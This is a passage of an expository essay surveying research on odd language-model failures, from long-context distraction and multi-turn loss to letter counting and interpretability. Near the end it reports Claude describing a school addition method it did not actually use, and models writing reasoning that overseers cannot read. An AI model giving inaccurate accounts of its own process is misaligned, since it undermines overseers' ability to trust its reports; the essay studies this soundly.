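The surrounding text can also affect whether a model finds a fact, as well as the fact's position. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, hid sentences such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in longer texts and asked small open models for the code. When the rest of the text was random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When it was similar sentences about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and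 21% at lengths of 8,000 tokens or more.

Liu explains this by the way attention works. The network gives each earlier token a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, so a passage can gain attention only if others lose it. In an invented example, the right sentence has a weight of 1,000, and 30,000 neutral tokens have a weight of 0.01 each, or 300 in total. The sentence gets 1,000 / 1,300, or 77% of the attention. Three rival sentences with a weight of 1,000 each would reduce its share to 23%, although they add hardly any length.

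Most of the errors, however, came from sentences that gave the same river a different code. These failures are not odd, because nothing in the text showed which code was right and a person would have failed too. When the rest of the text was about something else, the five models Liu tested were right 97% to 100% of the time in texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, so small models are good at finding a fact among neutral text.

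Competition might still matter in stories. A novel may contain hundreds of sentences in which Dumbledore speaks or acts and only one in which he dies. A reader knows that the death overrides everything before it, but a network that gives too much weight to the other sentences could write him as still alive. This is a conjecture, because Liu's task did not depend on the order of events.

### Does length itself do harm?

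A model may reason worse in a long text even when it finds everything it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They put the facts of a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. In a separate test, they asked the model to copy out the facts and the question, and counted only exact copies as correct.

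In prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Another task gave the model 50 numbers and asked for the sum of three of them. Its accuracy fell from 96% to below 40% when the prompt included only 7,000 tokens of essays.

The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space. They then hid the filler from the model's attention, which left only a gap in the numbering of positions. With 30,000 hidden tokens, accuracy still fell by 8 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. They concluded that input length alone reduces accuracy.

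Liu disputes this. The loss from hidden text was real, but hiding the text seems to have caused some of it. In the secret-code task with 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost no points when the filler was visible and 46 points when the same filler was hidden. Models are not trained on such long gaps.

Blank space also lowers scores more than neutral text of the same length. On multiple-choice questions, the same model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of blanks. So some of the harm that Du and colleagues blamed on length probably came from the unusual input. Liu did not test reasoning with longer neutral texts, and accepts that length may still affect it.

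The larger commercial models in Du and colleagues' study were much less sensitive to blank tokens. With 30,000 of them added, neither GPT-4o nor Gemini 2.0 lost any points on the sums. GPT-4o lost one point on the multiple-choice questions, and Gemini 2.0 gained six on mathematical word problems. Claude appears to have lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, but the study reports identical figures for Claude on the sums and on writing programs, so its results may contain a copying error.

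Long texts reduce accuracy more on tasks with several steps than on simple searches. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B found a single fact every time in texts of up to 28,000 tokens, but when it had to follow a variable through six steps, its accuracy was about 30% at 16,000 tokens. If the six steps were independent, a success rate of 82% at each would produce that result, so the low accuracy need not mean that the model loses the ability to reason in a long text.

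Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model copies out the relevant facts and then gets a new, short prompt containing only those facts and the question. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the original prompt, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on word problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% when there were no essays, so about six points of the 31-point gain may come from the copying itself.

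This is a good test of a constraint explanation because the new prompt contained only information the model had already found itself. Most of Mistral-7B's failures on the long versions therefore did not happen because it lacked a method for solving the problems.

### Less checking in long texts

Long contexts might harm accuracy by making models reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed passages from Shakespeare's plays before hard science and mathematics questions. The models wrote less reasoning than they did without the passages, although they had plenty of room. On the science questions, gpt-oss-120b went from 10,762 tokens of reasoning to 3,711, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%. Gemini 3 Flash cut its reasoning by much less, from 12,927 tokens to 10,922, and its accuracy stayed at 89.6%.

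The Shakespeare did not seem to confuse the models. Some wrote that it was irrelevant and went on to the problem. Most of what the models cut was checking. Qwen3-32B used 12% fewer tokens than usual to reach its first possible answer, and 36% fewer after it.

Rodionov and colleagues then took reasoning that was nearly finished, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time when there was no extra text before the problem, and 46% of the time when there were 16,000 tokens of it. With the extra text, it also wrote words such as "wait" and "but" less often. Since the reasoning up to that point was identical, the extra text must have made the model more likely to stop.

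The model thus has a critic of the kind nost described but uses it less when the input is long. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports related behaviour in four flagship models. They gave up on long searches or offered uncertain wrong answers well before their context windows were full.

### One message or several

Models can also fail in short conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same tasks either in one message or spread over several. One task asks how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In the multi-message version, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then reveals the numbers one message at a time.

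Across six kinds of task, the models scored on average 39% lower when the information came in pieces over several messages. When the researchers listed all the pieces in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the change in wording was not the main cause. The loss appeared with as few as two messages. Most of the conversations were far too short to fill a context window, and only the summary task was designed to test long inputs.

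Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times and separated the drop in performance into a loss of aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude is the score at the 90th percentile of the runs, close to the model's best, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, which suggests that the models could still do most of the tasks but did them much less consistently.

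The split makes the loss of ability look small, though. When answers are marked only right or wrong, a model that succeeds in two attempts out of ten gets a perfect aptitude score. If a model dropped from ten successes to two, its aptitude score would stay the same, and the whole decline would count as unreliability.

The researchers found that models often answered before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own wrong answers, much as in the experiments on self-conditioning. Random sampling was not the main cause of the unreliability, which stayed at around 30 points with the temperature at zero for both the model and the simulated user. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the other models.

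A further test helps to separate forgetting from this effect. It covered four of the tasks, and the figures are for GPT-4o:

| How GPT-4o received the task | Average score |
|---|---|
| In pieces, over several messages | 59.1% |
| In pieces, then all of them again in a last message | 76.6% |
| All the pieces in one message | 90.9% |

The reminder raised the score by 17.5 points, though some of that gain may come from the extra attempt. Missing information can't explain the remaining gap of 14.3 points, because the last message contained all the information. The earlier conversation, which included the model's own premature answers, must have caused that gap.

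The test gave models one advantage when a task came in pieces. In the conference version of the paper, Laban and colleagues (2026) point out that a model could answer after every piece and got credit for its best attempt, but had only one attempt when the task came in a single message.

Later models have improved somewhat. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

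*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) applied the same design to questions that require several facts, and let the models search a collection of documents. The loss averaged 11.7% across ten models, and unreliability rose by 47%. Some of this loss came from the search software, which did worse with conversational wording. *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether models use evidence from earlier in a conversation, found that GPT-5 was almost unaffected as conversations grew longer and software compressed them, while smaller open models got worse.

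Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that the problem is a gap between what users mean and how models interpret it, rather than a lack of ability in the models. GPT-4o's score of 90.9% on the complete list fits that view. But knowing when to wait for more information is also an ability, and a competent human assistant would ask Jay's friend how many snowballs he needs before answering.

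### Amnesia and lasting learning

A language model starts each session with nothing from earlier ones unless the software supplies it. People often compare this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form lasting memories of new events. A person with amnesia may reason well and talk sensibly, but ask the same question again a few minutes after hearing the answer. No one who knows about the condition would take this as a sign that the person can't think. Those who believe that models think in a different way can say the same about a model that repeats a mistake its user corrected the day before.

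The comparison with amnesia works only between sessions. Within a session, the model has the exact wording of everything in its context window, which is more than a healthy person remembers. Amnesia therefore can't explain why Dumbledore came back to life, or why the model in Sutskever's example fixes one bug by bringing back another, since both bugs are in the conversation.

People with amnesia can often get better at a physical skill through practice they do not remember. A model does not keep even this kind of learning from an ordinary chat. The chat does not change its network, so the thousandth conversation about a company's accounts starts with the same network as the first.

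This supports the view that language models are missing something, in this case the ability to learn lastingly from experience. A new employee remembers corrections and gradually needs less help, while a model with the same exam results may need the same corrections every week. Backlund and Petersson similarly noted that models did well on short tests but had not become digital co-workers, so "something is clearly missing". They cite a suggestion by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, that models lack the ability to stay coherent over long tasks.

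A lack of lasting learning would be a gap in the whole system, not necessarily in the trained network. Developers can already train the network further, but the systems people use do not normally do this after each conversation.

The usual reply is that a model can keep notes, as a person with amnesia might keep a diary. The strongest evidence for this is the million-move Towers of Hanoi experiment, where the text of each prompt replaced memory. But the researchers decided what to write down, and the task did not require the model to learn anything as it went.

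*Vending-Bench* is closer to real work, and its results are mixed. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept track of average daily sales and noticed that it sold more at weekends, so a model can pick up something new during a task without changing its network. But it never reread the long summaries it wrote in its scratchpad every day, though writing them may still have helped it reason. GPT-4o mini did not use its note-taking tools significantly more when its memory was smaller. The human player wrote down suppliers' addresses and account numbers for later use.

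Notes therefore help only if the model reads them. Newer models get better results on *Vending-Bench 2*, where they have notes and reminders and lose older text from their context, which suggests that they use notes better. But they are also more capable in other ways, so the scores don't show how much the notes contribute.

Notes suit some kinds of learning better than others. The note "Deliveries may arrive later in the day" would fit on one line and might have kept Claude from writing to the FBI. It is much harder to write down how to tell that a chart is too crowded, which a designer learns from years of practice and criticism. A long list of rules and examples might help, but it would take up space in the context window, and the model would have to find the right one each time. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test with vending machines at several sites, mentions benchmarks that measure whether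 models turn experience into abilities they can reuse.

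## Does the model know the answer but fail to show it?

A model can fail on a short prompt that contains everything it needs because the form of the question does not bring out an ability it has. In janus's sorting test, for example, GPT-3 succeeded 28% of the time with a plain description and 76% of the time with Python documentation. janus thought GPT-3 had a skill that it often failed to use, while nost thought GPT-3 was averaging over memorised tutorials.

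janus was unsure whether the weaker prompts triggered a different, inferior method or a corrupted version of the same one, and the percentages can't settle that. nost's practical advice works in either case. Instead of asking whether GPT-3 knows something, a user should ask how to express it in a form that is common in the training data.

### Guessing what the question wants

Sometimes the model does not attempt the task. According to nost, janus noticed this when trying to reproduce OpenAI's results on French-to-English translation. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3 sometimes wrote an empty line or repeated the French sentence. OpenAI had published average scores, which don't distinguish these failures from bad translations. If half of a model's replies are translations that score 0.4 and the other half aren't translations and score zero, the average is 0.2, the same as if every reply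 were a translation that scored 0.2.

Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-3's translation scores, but nobody can learn French from 100 pairs of sentences. GPT-3 must already have been able to translate, and the examples must mainly have shown it that a translation was wanted. A single example could even make the results worse, because GPT-3 sometimes treated the example's content as relevant to the next sentence.

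nost pointed out that this also distorts comparisons between models. A larger model is usually better at the task and better at guessing which task the prompt means, and a higher score mixes the two. Instruction tuning has since made the guessing much easier. Even in 2021, janus found that OpenAI's first instruction-tuned models followed one-line commands quite reliably, while base models reacted to them chaotically.

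The same problem arose in a dispute about nonsense questions, which GPT-3 often answered as if they were serious. It may have failed to detect the nonsense, or it may have been continuing a list of questions and answers in the usual way. In 2022 rictic, a user of the forum LessWrong, claimed that GPT-3 could often tell nonsense from serious questions if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real".

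Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, whether or not they made sense. To test this, he asked it 25 questions, most of them meaningful but odd. He also allowed a third answer, "I don't know", and added three examples.

GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, though the question makes sense and the answer is no (nine muses, eight planets). It answered that it didn't know whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, or whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. Five of its seven definite answers were right. Davis concluded that it seemed to tell the three categories apart better than chance, but not reliably. When he tried some of the questions with rictic's original prompt, GPT-3 still rejected the same meaningful questions, and it gave wrong answers where it had previously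 answered that it didn't know.

So the new prompt did bring out an ability that the plain question had hidden, but a weaker one than rictic had claimed. Prompts with only ordinary questions and obvious nonsense could not have shown this. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the same check applies to any prompt that seems to uncover a hidden skill.

### Right answers that come second

A model can also give the right answer a fairly high probability without choosing it. An OpenAI chart showed how models of different sizes answered questions about American presidents. It suggested that models with 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) identified every president as George Washington, and that models needed about 3 billion parameters to learn the order. nost doubted this, having seen smaller models get much more obscure facts right.

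nost gave several sizes of GPT-2 a list of the presidents with their dates in office, and recorded the model's prediction for the first token of each new name. The smaller models often did not rank the right name first, but it was often among their ten likeliest tokens. A test that counts only the first choice would miss this knowledge.

The result is suggestive, but many presidents share common first names such as James and John, so a model could rank the right first token highly without having learned who came next. nost also warned that the results might not hold for other prompts. Still, the test shows why "knows" and "doesn't know" are poor labels for a small model. As the model improves, the right name may move gradually from tenth place to first, but a reader who sees only its top choice would notice a sudden change.

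### Food at the end of the maze

nost's preferred solution was to stop relying on prompts. To find out whether a mouse can learn a maze, a researcher puts food at the end, so that the mouse has a reason to use whatever ability it has. GPT-3's training gave it no such reason to answer correctly, since it rewarded only accurate predictions of text. nost therefore proposed what the essay calls ecological evaluation, in which researchers train the model on the task before they test it. They can train it on solved examples, for instance, or make it part of a larger system that learns by reward and will draw on the model's abilities if they help.

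nost used this idea to criticise OpenAI's tests of GPT-3. With 10 to 100 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task. Either GPT-3 could do far more than those tests showed, or making the network 500 times larger had added very little. nost wrote that no amount of prompting could decide between these, but later withdrew the claim that no one knew. A method called P-tuning, published in March 2021, finds a good prompt by training instead of by hand, and it made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size. nost knew of no such results for very large models.

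One objection is that training may teach the model the ability the test is supposed to find. nost replied that researchers can get most of the benefit of training by adjusting only the network's bias terms, a small set of numbers that strengthen or weaken existing patterns. This makes it less likely that training created the ability but doesn't rule that out, because even a small adjustment can teach a simple task. The method is most convincing when the training examples could not contain the skill, as with 100 sentences of French.

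### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues at Google (2026) tested whether current models fail on facts because they never stored them or because they cannot retrieve them. The researchers wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

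To check whether a model had encoded a fact, the researchers gave it the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears, then asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question. They counted the fact as encoded if more than half of the model's gradable answers to either version were correct. They did not let the model write out any reasoning first, because it might then have worked out the answer from other facts.

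To count as knowing the fact, a model had to answer four questions without the Wikipedia text, again getting each right more than half the time. Two were direct, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two were reversed, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

The strongest of the 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without written reasoning, and 11% to 12% even with it. Calderon and colleagues conclude that when these models get a fact wrong, they have usually encoded it but fail to recall it.

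The size of this gap depends partly on the scoring rules, because a model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as having encoded a fact, but all four to count as knowing it. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would seem to have encoded 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but to know only 66% (0.9⁴), even though the tests were equally hard. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the effect of the rules is probably smaller, but we can't tell from the headline figures how much smaller.

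Comparisons that apply the same rules to different facts are more reliable. The table shows Gemini 3 Pro's results for facts from the most visited fifth and the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages. The last two columns cover only facts that the model had encoded.

| Source of the facts | Encoded | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most visited pages | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
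| Least visited pages | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |

The model had stored nearly as many of the rare facts, but it had much more trouble recalling them. Reversing the questions also made recall harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. But when models chose from several possible answers, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. The models could recognise the connection in both directions, so the difficulty was in producing the answer.

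When models trained to reason wrote out their reasoning, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. These facts need no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues think the reasoning mostly helps the model find what it has stored. They compare this to a person who has a name on the tip of their tongue and remembers it after thinking about related things.

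The researchers ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions, and found no significant effect. In GPT-3's sorting task, by contrast, changing the form of the prompt nearly tripled the success rate. The tasks differ, and rewording a clear question is a smaller change than switching the prompt to Python documentation. Still, the result suggests that for simple facts, the direction of a question now matters more than its exact wording.

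### Letters inside tokens

The usual explanation for miscounted letters is that the model never receives the letters. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, give the example of "strawberry", which may reach the model as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry". They argue that failing to count the Rs is closer to a limit of perception than of thought, and that we can't infer much from it about the model's cognitive abilities. Their argument uses the distinction between competence and performance, which Millière and Rathkopf had already applied to language models.

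However, a model could count the letters without seeing them. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a short proof.

Every token has a fixed spelling, so a network could store how many Rs each one contains and add up the numbers. For the three tokens in "strawberry", the sum is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. As *Understanding LLM Failures* points out, this shows only that tokens don't rule out exact counting, and experiments are needed to find what causes the errors.

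In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) looked for such causes in seven models, the best of which was GPT-4o. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly in 77.3% of words but found the position of its last occurrence in only 32.4%. Correct counting had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in the word (−0.05 on average). It correlated more strongly with the number of times the letter occurred (−0.31) and the length of the word (−0.21). The models were worse at finding a letter's position when the letter was inside a long token.

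This is evidence against the simplest version of the token explanation, in which more splitting causes more miscounting. But the models received every word in the study as tokens, so the comparison can't show how well they would have counted if they had received single letters.

The comparison with perception is also limited, because someone who hears "strawberry" over the phone doesn't see any letters either, but can still spell the word and count the Rs. Models can often do the same. Uzan and Pinter note that telling a model to spell the word first helps to some extent, because each letter then appears separately in the text. If a model can spell a word but answers without doing so, it has a way to make up for not seeing the letters and doesn't use it.

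Asking how many Rs are in "strawberry" is no longer a good test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that leading models answered this correctly in November 2025, but that small changes, such as adding an R to "strawberry" or using a made-up word, could still cause mistakes. It also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question. The examples came from a few deliberate attempts to make the models fail, so they don't show how common such mistakes were.

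### Counting things the model can see

Hidden letters can't explain mistakes in counting whole words. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five small open models how many times "apple" appeared in a list of ten apples. Each "apple" was one token. With spaces between the words, Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14 and Qwen2.5-1.5B always answered 8, but with commas, both answered 10.

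This is much like janus's sorting test, because commas contain no information about the answer. Venkatesh also found that the right count was present inside the network when the answer was wrong. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar for letters.

But commas did not help Llama-3.2-1B, which answered 8 in both formats. Extra tokens don't always make counting harder either. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), every model counted lists of random strings more accurately than lists whose items had about a quarter as many tokens. Random strings are easier to tell apart, which may have helped.

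Much stronger models also fail when the lists are longer. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count rows of identical items and recorded the length up to which each usually gave the exact number. Among the limits they could establish, the median was 50 items and none was above 627. Claude Fable 5 was nearly always right up to 317 items, then began to fail over a narrow range of lengths.

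The format of the list changed these limits a great deal. One leading model could count the letter "a" up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when section signs (§) did. A test that used only section signs would have greatly underestimated that model. But better formatting did not remove the limit. Across 16 models and 11 formats, differences between models accounted for 77% of the variation and format alone for 6%.

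Written reasoning didn't help on average either. In 77 models that could work with or without it, the median change was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with it. Dai and Fan suggest that notes are of little use when all the items look the same, because the model can't tell which item a note refers to. A person with a pencil can avoid this problem by crossing off each item. This failure is therefore better evidence that something is missing than a single miscounted word is, though the models may lack only a way to mark their place.

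### Abilities that the writers had

A model can spell a word before counting its letters, but it doesn't always do so. The AI researcher Jacob Pfau offers a possible explanation in *A null hypothesis for explaining LLM pathologies*. Nearly all the text a model learns from comes from people with good eyesight, memories that last from day to day, and tools they can rely on, so the model learns to write as if it had these too. Few people who write about a word need to spell it out to know what letters it has, so a model that imitates them may answer at once.

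Pfau compares the model to colour-blind people, who can go for years without realising that they see colours differently and often find out only from a test for it. He argues that a model similarly needs training on its own attempts in each area to learn what it can and can't do. He therefore expects many separate improvements rather than one moment when the odd failures stop. In his view, Gemini 3 had mostly overcome the problem in vision but not in managing memory between sessions.

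Pfau concludes that silly failures are almost always very weak evidence against the current approach to AI. His analogy with colour blindness doesn't support so strong a conclusion. People who learn that they are colour-blind still can't see the colours, though they may start reading the labels on the wires instead. His hypothesis explains why a model is confident when it is wrong about a picture, but not why it misread the picture. It best fits failures the model can work around, for example by spelling a word out, asking for a missing fact or using a tool.

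He reports no experiment, but the idea can be tested. If he is right, training a model to recognise its limits in one area should reduce confident mistakes there, even if its underlying ability stays the same, and should reduce them less in other areas.

### A total failure, and what changed it

The strongest case against blaming the form of the question came from unusual programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models 80 programming problems, such as adding two numbers or sorting a list. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of five esoteric languages, which their inventors made deliberately strange. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 22 points from ten examples in GPT-3's sorting test.

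The worst results were in Whitespace, a language in which only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. Every model scored 0% with every kind of prompt. The models also failed all eight attempts at each problem at a higher temperature, so bad luck in sampling can't explain the scores.

Sharma and Chopra then checked two other explanations, tokenisation and an unclear prompt. Current models have separate tokens for spaces, tabs and line breaks, and their tokenisers reproduced a correct Whitespace program exactly, so tokens did not prevent the models from writing the right characters. When they explicitly asked for nothing but spaces, tabs and line breaks, the models still added visible text, such as an introduction in English.

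They think the most likely cause is a lack of training data. The code-sharing site GitHub had 125 projects labelled as Whitespace and 684,596 labelled as Python. They acknowledge that they could not see the training data, and that proving this would take an experiment in which researchers invent a language and control how much of it a model sees.

A follow-up study, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), let models work as agents on the same problems. An agent could create files, run its programs any number of times and submit up to three answers to each problem, all in one long session per language. GPT-5.4, which had scored 0% in Whitespace, solved all 80 problems, and Kimi K2.5 went from 0% to 31.3%. The earlier scores were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed that the models could not write Whitespace.

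Feedback alone can't explain the improvement, because models in the first study also saw the results of running their code and could try again, up to five times. The agents had many more tries, and they could save what worked and use it on later problems. Writing to a file may also have helped them avoid the introductions and visible formatting normal in chat replies, though the study did not test that separately.

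The software only runs Whitespace programs, so the agents still had to write them. The original 0% therefore measured what the models could do in a few replies, and did not show that they were unable to write the language. But the agents may have learned some of the skill during the session, rather than already having all of it when they took the first test.

In Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands, the best agents depended more on their tools. They usually wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck code. GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 problems this way, but only 29 when it had to write Brainfuck directly. Sharma and colleagues report that forbidding such generators made almost no difference in Whitespace.

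The follow-up also tested whether weaker agents failed only because they had not thought of this method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems on its own and still solved 12 after receiving written advice to build a generator. With a small library of working code for building one, but no solutions to the problems, it solved 64. Sonnet could use the parts of a generator but had not managed to build them, so advice alone was not enough. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7 problems even with the library.

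## What is the model computing when it fails oddly?

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 fails to build a Brainfuck generator, it may have no method, or one that goes wrong at a single step. The failed programs can look the same in both cases. Most tests of language models vary the input and compare the outputs. Researchers can also read the numbers inside a network while it runs, and alter them to see what changes.

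### Reading a network and altering it

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, called the internal state, and each layer adds to those numbers. After the last layer, an output step turns the list into a score for every token that could come next.

The simplest way to read a model's internal state partway through its computation is the logit lens. As *Logit Lens & Tuned Lens* from Oliver's Notes explains, it applies the model's output step to an earlier layer, which shows the token the model would favour if it produced its output at that point. Early layers often give common words, and late layers usually give the word the model prints. The blogger nost described the method in *interpreting GPT*, as an observation about GPT-2 that they had not seen anywhere else.

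Researchers can use a probe to look for things other than the next word, such as a running total. They record the network's state on thousands of inputs for which they know the total, then fit a simple formula that predicts the total from that state. If the formula also works on new inputs, the state contains the total, but the network may not use it.

Researchers alter a network's internal state to find out what the network uses. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had correctly given "large" as the opposite of "small". Without changing the question, they replaced the parts of the model's state that respond to "small" with parts that respond to "hot", and the model gave the opposite of "hot". The replacement worked in English, French and Chinese, so the model seems to use the same process for opposites in all three languages.

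When the researchers changed "opposite" to "synonym" in the same way, the answer changed only once the new signal was about four times its normal strength. A result like this shows what a part of the network can do, but is weaker evidence of how much it normally contributes.

### An emoji that does not exist

In 2025, users noticed that some chatbots gave confused answers when asked for the seahorse emoji. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has no such emoji. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes GPT-5 producing a series of horses, unicorns and sea animals, broken up by remarks such as "Wait, no, yes, here you go, no, not at all."

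Theia Vogel, an independent researcher, examined this failure with the logit lens. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) summarises her finding that, in the late layers, the model builds a state combining "seahorse" with "emoji", which is what it would need to print a seahorse emoji if there were one. The output step then compares this state with a stored list of numbers for each token and gives the best match the highest score. Brian Huang, quoted in Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, likewise explains that the software picks the closest token, a fish, because none matches exactly.

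An invented example with three numbers per token shows how the fish emoji gets the highest score. The state is 0.6 for "horse-like", 0.9 for "sea creature" and 1 for "emoji". The output step scores a token by multiplying each of the token's numbers by the matching number in the state and adding the results.

| Token | Horse-like | Sea creature | Emoji | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.90 |
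| Horse emoji | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.60 |
| The word "seahorse" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.17 |

A seahorse emoji with the same three numbers as the state would have scored 2.17 and been chosen. Because no such emoji exists, the output step picks the best match available and cannot indicate that the match is poor. Once the fish emoji is in the text, the model can identify it as the wrong animal but cannot delete it, and its next attempt goes through the same output step.

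The model treats the seahorse emoji as real, so Spicker is too generous in arguing that its knowledge of the world is correct here and that more facts would therefore not help. According to heise, Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly and mentioned Vogel's blog post, so having the right fact does seem to help. Vogel, quoted in *llms and the seahorse emoji*, points out that many people are also convinced the emoji exists, and that this is a reasonable guess when so many other sea animals have one. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018.

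The string of wrong animals makes the failure odd. A person with the same false belief would look through the emoji keyboard, find no seahorse and probably give up. The model's process is coherent, and it works for emoji that exist. This is good support for the different-cognition reading, though the logit lens only reads the model's internal state. Altering that state would give stronger evidence. For example, replacing the "seahorse" part with "octopus" should make the model print an octopus emoji at once.

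### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The same researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers when it has to answer immediately. For 36 + 59, it uses two paths at the same time. One path adds approximate values, something near 36 and something near 60, to get a sum of about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, and determines that the sum must end in 5. Later layers combine the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

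When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found no sign of this method in the model's computation. They think the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, and separately developed its own way of adding during training.

This method is strange, but it works if the estimate is less than five away from the true sum. If the estimate were 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be ten too low. A child who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85. The same wrong answer can come from two different processes, and a teacher's usual explanation, a forgotten carry, would be wrong for the model.

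The path for last digits also works outside arithmetic exercises. In a table of astronomical measurements, one period began at minute 6 and the earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The part of the network that handles 6 and 9 was active when the model predicted that the period would end at minute 45. It was also active when the model had to supply the year for a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal started in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed to 1998, as expected if that part supplies the last digit.

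The network adds partly by using a memorised table of one-digit sums, but most people have memorised such a table too. It can apply the table to problems that look nothing like a sum, which is hard to explain as recall of similar exercises.

### Reasoning that nobody can read

Claude's description of what it did didn't match what it actually did, and the written reasoning of reasoning models may also fail to describe their computation. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose found that many of the 14 models he studied, though not the Claude models, wrote reasoning that people and other models could not follow, then gave a readable answer. The reasoning became harder to read on harder questions.

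The strange text seemed useful, since accuracy fell by 53% when a model had to rely on only the readable parts of its reasoning. But across several attempts at the same question, Jozdien found no correlation between how readable an attempt was and whether it was correct. The less readable attempts should have done better if the strange text were a superior private language, and worse if it were harmful noise.

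The drop of 53% is weaker evidence of hidden meaning than it may seem. Removing text also removes the extra computation each token provides, and it leaves the model to continue from reasoning full of gaps, which is unlike anything it would normally write. Replacing the unreadable parts with meaningless filler of the same length would help separate these causes. If accuracy recovered, the model needed the extra computation rather than the words themselves.

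Jozdien also considers the possibility that some of the text is left over from training. Reinforcement learning rewards a whole attempt, so it can reinforce odd phrases that happened to appear in successful attempts but didn't contribute to their success. Such phrases would provide little evidence of how the model reaches its answers.

### Good routes from a bad map

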